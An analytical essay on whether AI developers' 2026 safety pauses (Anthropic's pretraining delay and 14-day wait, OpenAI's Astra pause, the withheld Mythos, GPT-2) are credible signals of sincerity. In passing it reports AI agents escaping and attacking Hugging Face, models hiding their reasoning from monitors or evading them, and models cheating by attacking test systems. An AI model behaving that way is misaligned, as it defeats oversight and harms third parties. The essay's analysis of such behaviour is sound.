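Few people noticed that explanation. Anthropic got little publicity from the delay, so g was probably small, which makes the sacrifice look more sincere in hindsight. But a signal that nobody notices cannot reassure anybody at the time. The size of c is also uncertain. ChatGPT's success showed that an early chatbot could be enormously valuable, but Anthropic had to decide before anyone knew this, so its motives have to be judged by the loss it expected.

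*Decoding Intentions* warns that signals are noisy, because companies send some by accident and may send several that contradict one another. CSET's *Summary of Decoding Intentions* adds that businesses may think about costs differently from governments. A regulator may see a six-month delay as a great sacrifice when the company sees it as ordinary product planning, or the other way round.

### Anthropic's delay of pretraining

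Anthropic's delay in November 2026 was far more conspicuous than its first. On 30 November, Amodei announced that pretraining would start in January at the earliest, rather than in November, and he measured the loss in time rather than money. In the passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, he called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

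A six-week delay would use up about half of a three-month lead, but only if rivals kept going at full speed. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI had already delayed training its most powerful models after one of them got around security safeguards. If Anthropic's main rival has recently lost a similar amount of time, Anthropic gives up less of its position by delaying.

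Some other costs were limited too. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), Anthropic's current products stayed on sale, so the company did not lose existing revenue. *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (EconoTimes, 2026) noted that the delay applied to pretraining and not to all of the company's research. One commenter on LessWrong asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining one set of models and be moving its computers to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. If so, c would be close to zero.

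An outsider cannot easily rule this out. A January start shows a delay only if the company had planned to start in November, and confirming that would take internal schedules or records of how Anthropic used its computers. Another commenter replied that a fake pause would be such an egregious deception that someone inside would expose it. This argument is reasonable, because Amodei's public statement made a lie more dangerous for the company. But it is weaker if the pause was real and happened to suit the schedule, because employees would then have less to expose.

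Rojas reported that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on advancing its models to projects such as alignment. This may be better evidence of sincerity than the six weeks, because skilled researchers are scarce and Anthropic would still be giving up their work on advancing its models after January if they stay in their new jobs. Their colleagues would know whether the transfers were real, and outsiders could look for changes in what the transferred employees publish. The test will be how many are still working on safety in, say, a year.

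The purposes of the delay are harder to interpret. Better alignment and security would reduce the danger to the public, but even a company with no interest in safety would want to stop competitors from stealing its model weights, which are among its most valuable property. Yoder describes the same difficulty between states, where observers often cannot tell which of a state's interests a cooperative act serves. But Amodei also admitted that Anthropic's alignment and security had fallen short of the standard it wanted for its next models. The admission is awkward for the head of a newly listed company, and critics can cite it against Anthropic if it starts training without visible improvements.

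Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, the largest on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Amodei announced the delay eleven days later, so the announcement could not have raised the price at which Anthropic sold those shares. This removes one possible part of g, but the timing may also have lowered c. If Amodei had announced the delay before the offering, cautious investors might have paid less, which would have made the delay a more convincing sacrifice.

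Reputation still matters to Anthropic after the listing, because it can sell more shares later and its employees and founders benefit from a high share price. It also stood to gain politically, since Amodei's legislative proposals came shortly before a new Congress was due to take its seats. One LessWrong commenter found the timing suspicious.

A public share price gives outsiders a new way to roughly estimate g − c, using the judgment of people with money at stake. If investors expect a halt to cost the company more than it brings in, the price should fall when they hear about it, and if they expect a net gain, it should rise. A clear fall would suggest that the halt met the first half of the separating condition. The price movement on 30 November would be hard to interpret, however, because investors learned of the delay, the staff transfers and Amodei's legislative proposals all at once.

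Amodei's announcement is thus modest evidence of sincerity, and that evidence could become stronger. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An extension would be harder to explain as a natural gap between training runs, particularly if competitors moved ahead in the meantime.

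### OpenAI's postponed listing

OpenAI's decision not to list its shares in 2026 did not halt any training, release or use of AI. But Altman gave safety as the reason, and news outlets had been reporting on the plan to list for almost a year, so outsiders can compare his explanation with earlier ones.

In December, Fortune (2025) cited an October Reuters report that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, was aiming for a 2027 listing. Altman said on a podcast that week that he was "0%" excited about being chief executive of a public company. By late January the plan seemed to have sped up, and Fortune (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI was racing to list in the fourth quarter of 2026, ahead of Anthropic.

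On 8 June OpenAI announced that it had confidentially filed draft paperwork for an IPO. It could go public as soon as the autumn, according to Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026), but the company warned that it "may be a while" because some of its plans would be easier to carry out as a private company.

Commercial reasons for waiting emerged later in June, when the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI was leaning towards listing in 2027. According to Quartz's summary, advisers told Altman that he could wait for a $1 trillion valuation or list sooner for less, and he refused to accept less. The Decoder mentioned volatile technology markets, the weak performance of SpaceX's shares after its listing, OpenAI's heavy losses and a stall in the number of ChatGPT users. Later that summer, Friar told staff that OpenAI would be public in 2027 or sooner and that the $122 billion it had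 raised in March gave it flexibility, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s CFO told staff it will go public in 2027, or sooner*.

On 11 September, Altman ruled out taking OpenAI public in 2026, saying in an interview that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Estrada (2026, *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*) called this the first on-the-record confirmation and wrote that safety concerns were "contributing" to the delay. Stan (2026, *Sam Altman rules out an OpenAI listing in 2026*) was more sceptical, pointing out that the listing date had been 2027 for months while the explanation changed between readiness, valuation and safety, but added that this did not make the safety explanation untrue.

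The earlier reports suggest that waiting was already cheap and potentially profitable before Altman publicly connected it with safety. OpenAI had plenty of cash, and Altman was holding out for a better price. A strategic company in that position would probably have waited too, so the postponement alone is almost no evidence of sincerity.

However, Altman had made this connection before September. The Decoder's *OpenAI's IPO slips as Altman tells staff to expect a public offering* covers a June message in which he told employees that progress on self-improving AI might delay the listing, because there "might be good reasons to be a private company during that time". He sent it before the *New York Times* reported the commercial reasons. This makes it more likely that he held the concern, but he could have held it for months without it changing what he did. By the definition used here, Altman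 was sincere only if OpenAI would have listed in 2026 without that concern.

In September, Altman gave up the option of listing that autumn after all. With share markets still unsettled, the option may not have been worth much. Anthropic's record offering in November suggests that investors were more willing to buy than OpenAI's advisers had feared, but Altman could not have known that when he spoke. His announcement also had a possible benefit. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) observed in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* that it put pressure on Amodei, who was calling for slower development while his own company prepared to list.

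Altman would have made a much stronger case by turning down a listing at the $1 trillion he wanted. He told Fortune that OpenAI needs to be able to make decisions that are not obviously in its shareholders' interest. The explanation he gave in September will look more credible if OpenAI uses its remaining time as a private company to make an expensive safety decision that public investors would have resisted.

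### Whether rich companies can buy credibility

A company that has just raised $81 billion can afford a halt that would ruin a small laboratory. Critics may reasonably object that such a company can buy a reputation for caution with spare cash, so the dollar cost of its precautions doesn't show that it is sincere.

The separating condition compares the cost of a halt with the private gain from it, regardless of the developer's wealth. An indifferent company would refuse to pay $300 million for $100 million worth of publicity, even if it could easily afford to.

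The objection is strong because the private gain usually grows with the company. If a halt raised the value of a $1 trillion company by 0.1%, through public trust or favourable rules, its owners would gain $1 billion, and a cost of $300 million would no longer distinguish a sincere company from a strategic one. For a company worth $10 billion, the same 0.1% would be only $10 million. Observers should therefore measure the cost of a halt against what the company stands to gain or lose. For a leading developer, this means lost time is better evidence of sincerity than lost money, although a rich company can recover some of the time by buying more computing power.

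It also matters who bears the cost. When a chief executive orders a halt, shareholders bear most of the cost, while the chief executive gets much of the public credit. A halt that is expensive for the company may therefore leave the chief executive better off, unless they own a large share of the company or could lose their job over it.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) studied how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and found two deeper problems. One is that AI might bring so much wealth and power that sums that look enormous today would later seem trivial. An aggressive state could make large sacrifices now, then drop its restraint once it had the advantage. A developer that expected to control such a technology could reason the same way, and its private gain from being trusted in the meantime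 might exceed any sacrifice it could make.

The other problem is that intentions change. Leaders leave, and people who were cautious when they had little power may become less so when they have a lot. Even a perfectly convincing halt reveals only the motives that the people who ordered it had at the time. Patell and Guest therefore see more promise in measures that change an actor's later incentives than in costs that only reveal its present intentions, though they expect these measures to be technically difficult and politically hard to sustain.

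## Withholding a model while still using it

A developer that withholds a model from the public loses sales, but it can keep using the model, choose who else gets access, and gain publicity by calling it dangerous. A developer indifferent to the danger might willingly do this for a few months, so withholding a release is weak evidence of sincerity.

The two best-known cases are seven years apart, and Dario Amodei was involved in both.

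### GPT-2 in 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent text. In its announcement, *Better Language Models and Their Implications*, the company said it would not release the full model because it was worried about malicious uses, such as fake news articles, impersonation and automated spam. It also withheld the training data and training code. But it did publish a research paper, with Amodei among the authors, and a version of the model about a twelfth of the size. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and hoped it would start a discussion about how to publish more powerful models.

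Many researchers objected. Anima Anandkumar, who directed machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI of spreading hype and fear while preventing other scientists from reproducing its work. Several journalists had been able to try the model before the announcement, which made the decision look more like a publicity campaign. Others thought withholding the model was pointless because competitors would soon catch up. But some defended OpenAI, including Jeremy Howard of the teaching group fast.ai, who thought such models could flood the internet with plausible text.

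OpenAI then released the model in stages, with a larger version in May, a still larger one in August and the full model on 5 November. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, researchers from Brown University, had trained and released their own model of the same size, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

In November OpenAI reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although some people had discussed using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. It also reported that misuse was possible. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had adapted the model to write extremist propaganda, and a Cornell survey had found that people considered its text fairly credible.

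The lack of misuse before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019 doesn't settle whether the precaution was necessary, because most people did not have the full model. The period after the release is more informative because anyone could download it. The feared flood of fake text did not follow, so OpenAI probably overestimated the danger of this model, though it could have been sincerely mistaken.

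The evidence about OpenAI's motive is mixed. The company sold no language models in 2019, so delaying GPT-2's full release cost it almost no revenue and brought it enormous publicity. A month after the announcement OpenAI created a for-profit arm, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion in it. A company acting out of self-interest could easily have made the same announcement. But a company that wanted to keep the technology for itself would not have released the full model to everyone, including its rivals, nine months later. GPT-2 was also of little practical use to OpenAI's own staff, so few people asked what the company was doing with it before the release.

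### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

The public learned of Mythos in March 2026, when a data leak exposed a draft announcement. Anthropic then confirmed that it was testing a model that was a "step change" in capabilities, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. The draft described a large lead in cyber capabilities and a plan to give defenders early access, so Anthropic had planned a restricted release before the leak. But Anthropic had written the draft for publication, so it does not show what executives said in private.

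On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could find and repair flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic said Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The partners included Amazon and Google, both large investors in Anthropic. Any honest attempt to protect the world's software would probably include them, though a critic could call their inclusion favouritism.

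Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry, pointed out that Anthropic had not published the model's false-positive rate, which is how often it reports a flaw where there is none. A tool that reports thousands of flaws is much less impressive if most are imaginary, because experts must check each one. She and other critics also objected that independent researchers could not test the model. The security company AISLE gave small, freely available models some of the code in which Mythos had found flaws, and they found many of the same ones. However, AISLE had shown them the relevant passages, and finding those in a large program is much of the work.

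Anthropic replied that most of the flaws were still unpatched, so publishing the details would help attackers. Instead, it published cryptographic fingerprints of some of its reports, which would let it prove later that it had written them in April. It also said that human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating on 89% of them. That was useful, but it did not give the false-positive rate for everything the model had flagged.

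Outside evidence soon followed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had access to Mythos, reported in April that the model solved 73% of its expert-level hacking exercises. Mythos was also the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-protected one. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said it had fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found.

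Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used data-transfer tool curl, was less impressed. He received a report from someone with access to Mythos that listed five "confirmed" security flaws. His team accepted only one, of low severity, and he concluded that the excitement had been mainly marketing. Curl is a hard target because it is unusually well tested, but four rejections out of five are the kind of result that Khlaaf had wanted Anthropic to publish. Together, the tests indicate that the model had a real capability but performed very differently from one program to another.

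### A real capability and a safety motive

Proof that Mythos could break into computers does not prove that Anthropic withheld it for that reason. A strategic developer would have the same commercial reasons to restrict a dangerous model as a harmless one, and real danger would make safety a more believable excuse.

The institute's tests help a little. Suppose an observer who doubts the danger thinks a sincere developer would have withheld Mythos with probability 0.5 and a strategic one with probability 0.4, a likelihood ratio of 1.25. After reading the test results, the observer raises the probability for a sincere developer to 0.8, because such a developer is more likely to halt when the danger is real. If the probability for a strategic developer stays at 0.4, the ratio rises only to 2. To raise it much further, the observer would need a reason to think that a strategic developer would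 have released the model.

By the end of April the institute had found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had hacking skills similar to those of Mythos. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards. This suggests that a company could sell such a model profitably, and that Anthropic therefore gave up profit by withholding Mythos. Critics can reply that Anthropic had commercial reasons to wait, since Mythos was expensive to run and the company was short of computing power.

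In October, Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, he said that Anthropic first had Mythos-class models in February but made them generally available only in June, once it had stronger safeguards against hacking. He thought that by waiting, Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The lead was clearly temporary, since by October Anthropic itself said that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

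The June release fits the safety explanation, because Anthropic ended the halt when it had the safeguards it said it was waiting for. But Amodei chose which sacrifices to list in his own defense. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes does not, and that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that outsiders cannot easily see.

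Anthropic gave up four months in which it could have sold a better product than its rivals, but it could still use that product itself during that time.

### What a developer gains from internal use

Internal use is a developer's own use of a model it has not released. It mattered little when models mostly wrote text, but they now do much of the programming and some of the research used to build their successors.

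OpenAI slowed the release of Astra on safety grounds in the summer of 2026. In September Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its programming product Codex, wrote that Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage" while it was not generally available. He said that productivity had risen so much that OpenAI had brought some of its plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes the post alongside OpenAI's figures on internal use, which show that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. Sottiaux had a product to promote, and OpenAI may have been entirely sincere about the danger, but he was still describing the period of restricted access as a commercial advantage.

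Anthropic also makes heavy use of models it does not release. In August it disclosed "Model 2", which its staff used for coding, agentic work (longer tasks that a model carries out by itself) and generating data. It had no plans to release the model, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The case shows that a model can be valuable to a developer without earning revenue, but it was not a precautionary decision, because Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions that it trains and never intends to sell.

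The advantage can compound. In November METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Suppose a developer's new model doubled the speed of research compared with working without AI, while public models increased it by half. Over its own four-month safety halt, the developer would make eight months' worth of progress and a competitor using public models would make six, leaving the developer two months further ahead.

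OpenAI and Anthropic each have unreleased models, which limits the advantage either gains over the other by withholding them. People who depend on public models fall behind, including those at smaller companies, academic researchers and many governments. A model that can break into most computer networks would give its owner a more direct kind of power, and other people could hardly prepare for a capability they had never seen.

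A developer can also limit what outsiders do with the models it does release. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, its safeguards openly sent certain questions about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. For people developing frontier AI models, Fable 5 kept answering, but Anthropic made it less effective without telling them (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic estimated that this restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic and argued that it avoided speeding up those most willing to break the company's terms. After criticism, Anthropic decided to make the restriction visible. The safety case for such a limit is that risk grows as more people build frontier AI, but Anthropic builds it too, and the limit applied to its competitors.

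### The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI

By November 2026 some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI were discussing whether to stop releasing frontier models altogether. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. In internal tests the models had been difficult or impossible to contain. Some had hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading version of it.

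Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use only, while others wanted to stop training new ones. Some of those who favoured internal use imagined that companies would still sell products that drew on the models, for use in business, science and mathematics. Withholding a model would then cost a developer much less, because it could earn money from the model's work without letting anyone else control it.

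Keeping a model inside the company would prevent customers from misusing it, but the model itself could still do harm. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model carried out the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. OpenAI's spokesperson said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Several employees still feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

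These employees have better information than the public, and many would lose money if their companies stopped releasing models, so their alarm is fairly good evidence that the concern is real. It is weaker evidence about the motives of the executives who would make the decision, because an executive who cared only about power could accept the whole safety argument and respond by restricting the model to internal use.

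A strategic company might also prefer to withhold its best models from the public to avoid a backlash, and it could present this as caution. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in AdamYedidia's *Dwarkesh on public model release* (2026), thinks that releasing ever more advanced models may become very unpopular, and that developers may worry about a strong reaction from the government.

### Anthropic's 14-day wait

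On 30 November Amodei announced that, for the first 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making future models more capable. He called the commitment an experiment and a small first step. Häggström (2026) reproduces it in full in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*.

The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models. Without a delay, Anthropic could start using a new model to develop its successor the day the new model was finished. Amodei argues that even a short delay prevents this, and Anthropic may lengthen the delay over time.

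The commitment still lets Anthropic use the new model during the 14 days for safety research, security work or ordinary product development, and continue capabilities research with its previous best model. The wait begins only after training, so the commitment does not clearly cover an unfinished version that is already better than the company's other models. Someone also has to decide which models advance the frontier and which projects are aimed at improving capabilities. A better programming tool, for example, may help safety researchers and capabilities researchers equally.

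Amodei himself and others have proposed stricter rules. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait longer. A writer on LessWrong would restrict all internal use except safety testing during a waiting period (annawang, 2026, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*). The period would start when the developer gave an auditor a digital fingerprint of the model, so an outsider would know the date. Patel would start the wait at public release, arguing that a model too risky for the public is certainly too risky to build its own successor. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let developers use only publicly released models in their research.

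| Proposal | What the developer may not do | When the wait starts | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's experiment | Use the new model to make later ones more capable | After training | 14 days |
| Amodei's proposed law | The same, at every frontier company | After training | 60 to 90 days at first |
| annawang | Use the new model for anything except safety testing | When an auditor receives its fingerprint | 10 days at first, perhaps rising to 90 |
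| Patel | Use the new model to train its successor | At public release | For example, 60 days |
| Brinton | Use any unreleased model for research | No fixed start | Until public release |

Patel's and Brinton's rules would stop a developer from gaining a research advantage by withholding a model. They would also give the developer a reason to release a dangerous model early, because it could not use the model in its research until then.

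Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants Anthropic to stop altogether, ridiculed the 14-day wait. He calculated that if Anthropic were six generations of models away from losing control, the waits would give humanity 6 × 14 = 84 days. He generously assumed that no progress would happen during each wait. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, accounted for research continuing with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable, and estimated that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

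Lifland expects the wait to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period of rapid progress. He thinks this is worthwhile, partly as practice for longer waits. The six-week delay of pretraining sounds like a greater sacrifice, but he estimates that it would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research would continue. He thinks that figure is slightly too low. Both estimates come from the same forecasting model, made by Lifland's organisation, so they do not confirm each other.

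A wait that delays Anthropic so little can't be strong evidence of sincerity. The announcements do not seem to have alarmed investors, since the company's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. Nolan (2026), however, noted in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic was facing mounting criticism from AI safety advocates. Amodei's defenders can fairly say that a 60-day wait would be far more expensive for a company whose competitors did not wait at all. Häggström answers that a company on course to destroy the world should delay regardless of what others do.

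### Does the halt bind the developer's own use?

An observer judging a withheld release should ask whether the developer has also stopped using the model itself. If so, it has given up the main thing a strategic developer would want to keep. Suppose withholding a model costs $300 million in lost sales and brings in $350 million worth of publicity and goodwill. A developer indifferent to the model's risks would withhold it and gain $50 million. If it also had to give up internal use worth $400 million, it would lose $350 million overall and would release the model instead.

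How much failing this test counts against a developer depends on the danger the developer describes. Anthropic said it was withholding Mythos because criminals might use it to attack computers. That reason doesn't apply to its own engineers, so Anthropic could sincerely keep the model from the public while still using it. Its internal use leaves the motive uncertain but doesn't contradict the explanation. If a developer says that it cannot control a model, or that AI is improving itself too quickly, then internal use is part of the danger. A developer that gives either reason while using the model to build its successor is not acting on that reason.

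By this test, the 14-day wait is a better kind of signal than the four-month delay of Mythos, though a much smaller one. If the rule had applied in February, it would have restricted one kind of internal use for about an eighth of the time the public went without the model. The Straits Times also reported that Anthropic had postponed full internal deployment of a frontier model. That postponement could be more persuasive than either, depending on how long it lasted and how many employees were already using the model.

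## Criteria fixed before the decision

Anthropic committed to the 14-day wait before it knew which model the wait would delay or how close its rivals would be. A developer with no such rule can halt over a danger when its model is late anyway, and play down the same danger just before a profitable launch. A developer that has published its criteria has less room to do this, so a halt that follows from them is better evidence of its motive.

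Suppose halting would suit a strategic developer about a fifth of the time. If the developer can choose when to halt, a suitable moment will probably come within a year, so an observer might give it a 0.6 probability of halting that year, compared with 0.9 for a sincere developer. A halt then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, which raises the observer's probability that the developer is sincere from 0.3 to only 0.39. Now suppose the developer has published a rule, and a test result meets the rule's criteria on a date that nobody chose. A strategic developer halts only if that date happens to suit it, with probability 0.2. The likelihood ratio is then 4.5, and the observer's probability rises from 0.3 to 0.66.

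Outsiders also learn more when a developer with a published rule carries on. Under the same numbers, if a result meets the criteria for halting, a sincere developer ignores it with probability 0.1 and a strategic one with probability 0.8. Seeing the developer continue therefore lowers the observer's belief that it is sincere from 0.3 to 0.05. Without a rule, outsiders would seldom know that the developer had reason to halt.

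If heavy penalties for breaking a rule made a strategic developer comply 80% of the time, the public would be safer. But the ratio for a halt would fall to about 1.1, so compliance would be almost no evidence of motive. Better evidence would be that the developer had accepted the penalties when it could still have refused them.

These calculations assume that the developer cannot influence when a result meets the criteria. In practice, the developer usually designs and runs the tests and interprets the results, so the value of a rule depends on its details.

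### The parts of a rule

A complete rule states the trigger, the test, who judges the result, the required action, the condition for resuming, and how the rule can be amended. The table shows a sample rule for hacking ability beside the corresponding parts of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version OpenAI applied to Astra. That framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. A model at the Critical level needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

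| Part | Sample rule | OpenAI's framework, for Critical hacking ability |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The developer cannot rule out that the model breaks into well-defended networks at least one time in ten | The model can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or devise and carry out novel attacks from a general goal |
| Test | 50 attempts on networks that the training staff have never seen; two or more successes meet the trigger | Automated tests with preset warning levels, expert investigation if needed, then an overall judgment |
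| Who judges | A committee that the chief executive cannot appoint or dismiss | An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends, the chief executive or a delegate decides, a board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it |
| Required action | Within 24 hours, stop all training and use of the model except safety testing | "halt further development" |
| Resumption condition | A hired team fails for 30 days to get around the model's safeguards, or the model passes a single retest | OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard |
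| Amendment | Stricter terms apply at once; looser ones apply after 90 days, and never to a model already in training | The advisory group recommends and the company's leadership decides, with a review at least once a year |

Under the sample rule, if a model succeeds in 31 of its 50 attempts, the committee has nothing to interpret and the developer stops work within a day.

A model that succeeds twice, a rate of 4%, is a borderline case. A model with a true success rate of 10% would still have two or fewer successes about 11% of the time. The committee can't confidently rule out that higher rate, so the developer must halt. With a single success the developer could have carried on, because a model with a 10% rate would have one success or none only about 3% of the time.

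The developer can then use its one retest of 50 more attempts. The model passes if it succeeds at most four times in all 100 attempts. If it succeeds once more, for three in total, work resumes. The limit of one retest matters because a developer that could repeat the original test 20 times and count only the best result would have about an even chance of passing a model that succeeds, on average, in one of every ten attempts.

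Without fixed numbers, an executive with a launch date to meet could sincerely dismiss two successes as luck. The sample rule will sometimes stop a harmless model, and the developer accepts this before knowing which model that will be.

The action OpenAI's rule requires is as strong as the sample's, but other parts of the rule are looser. People can argue about how many systems are "many" and which ones are "hardened". The company's leadership appoints the advisory group for one-year terms and can decide without it. The framework describes safeguards in detail only for the High level, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. If a model reached Critical first, OpenAI would have to write the resumption condition while that model was on hold.

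The condition for ending a pause should also be a finding rather than a date, because a two-week pause ends after two weeks whether or not anyone has fixed the problem. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI director, made a similar argument in August. According to Axios, she said that pacing means companies giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not a fixed delay.

### The Astra pause

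Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's Critical level, but a different problem had already interrupted training. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered that a swarm of its agents was attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and moved to shut it down. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks in late July. Astra had no part in the attack, and the framework did not require this pause. The framework bases halts on a model's capabilities and calls only for a review of safeguards when they fail.

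On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from tests and expert assessments that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused only the internal work on Astra that did not meet new, stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

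OpenAI gave a fuller account on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The two-week pause had applied to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as was a significant amount of other work on Astra. OpenAI had also expanded its automatic monitoring, which used computing power equal to roughly 20% of that used to run the monitored models.

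The new monitoring came with a rule that staff are expected to pause an activity if the system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The same day, OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because models were approaching or reaching the framework's Critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

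OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was Critical and said its safeguards were now good enough for release. OpenAI released the model to the public two days later, initially limiting the most advanced hacking functions to a group of testers.

### Two readings of the Astra pause

OpenAI's defenders can point out that it first published the framework in December 2023, long before it knew which model would reach the top level. It also restricted work when it merely couldn't rule that level out, which is a weaker finding than its rule named. Outsiders couldn't see the test results, so a company trying to avoid the rule could have kept testing quietly until after the launch.

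OpenAI also seems to have used the time. When it tested attempts to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test gave the models very hard tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried to cheat in 56% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI later added a caution to *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable.

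Sceptics can reply that the two-week pause, the most conspicuous part of the halt, followed the Hugging Face attack. They can argue that any company whose agents were breaking into other people's computers would have stopped to repair its systems, if only to avoid lawsuits. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI told reporters its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". That may be true of the safeguards as a whole, but the statement makes it harder to tell which delays the rule caused.

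OpenAI also did less than the rule's plain wording seems to require. The rule called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified Critical safeguards, but OpenAI paused only work that fell below its new security standard. It made the formal finding four days after restarting its largest run, so by then there was little left to halt. OpenAI wrote the new standard, judged that Astra met it, and stood to profit from the release.

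By then, OpenAI had arguably specified the safeguards, as the rule required. But this resumption condition was weak, because a developer in a hurry could satisfy it by writing a document.

The 7 August announcement is the best evidence in OpenAI's favour, because the company reported an inconvenient result it could have kept private. That evidence is weakened because calling Astra's hacking ability Critical also advertised the model. The delay was also short, with only 27 days between the announcement and the release, and outsiders do not know when OpenAI had originally planned to launch.

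The evidence for the rating comes from OpenAI itself. *Path to Astra* describes a test on 20 recent, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra succeeded much more often than Sol in exploiting them to run its own code, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. In expert-led assessments, it built an attack that escaped a well-protected browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer itself. If these results are accurate, OpenAI did not invent the danger. OpenAI said it was reporting the two unknown flaws to the maintainers of the affected software, who could confirm that part of the results.

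OpenAI's documents give some reason to doubt that the safeguards were strong enough to justify the September release, even if the danger was real. OpenAI describes monitoring the model's written reasoning as an additional layer of protection, but its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less likely than Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. Astra could also sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers told it to carry out sabotage.

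### Anthropic's safeguards and its quieter pause

On 14 August, between OpenAI's two announcements, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report in which it said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the report's safeguards. The contrast was surprising because Anthropic has a more cautious reputation than OpenAI.

Anthropic was less confident in the report than that position suggests. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". Axios reported that the company was also less sure than before of its assessment of the unreleased Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. Once every new model gets nearly full marks on a test, the test can't serve as a trigger, and the company has to rely on judgment.

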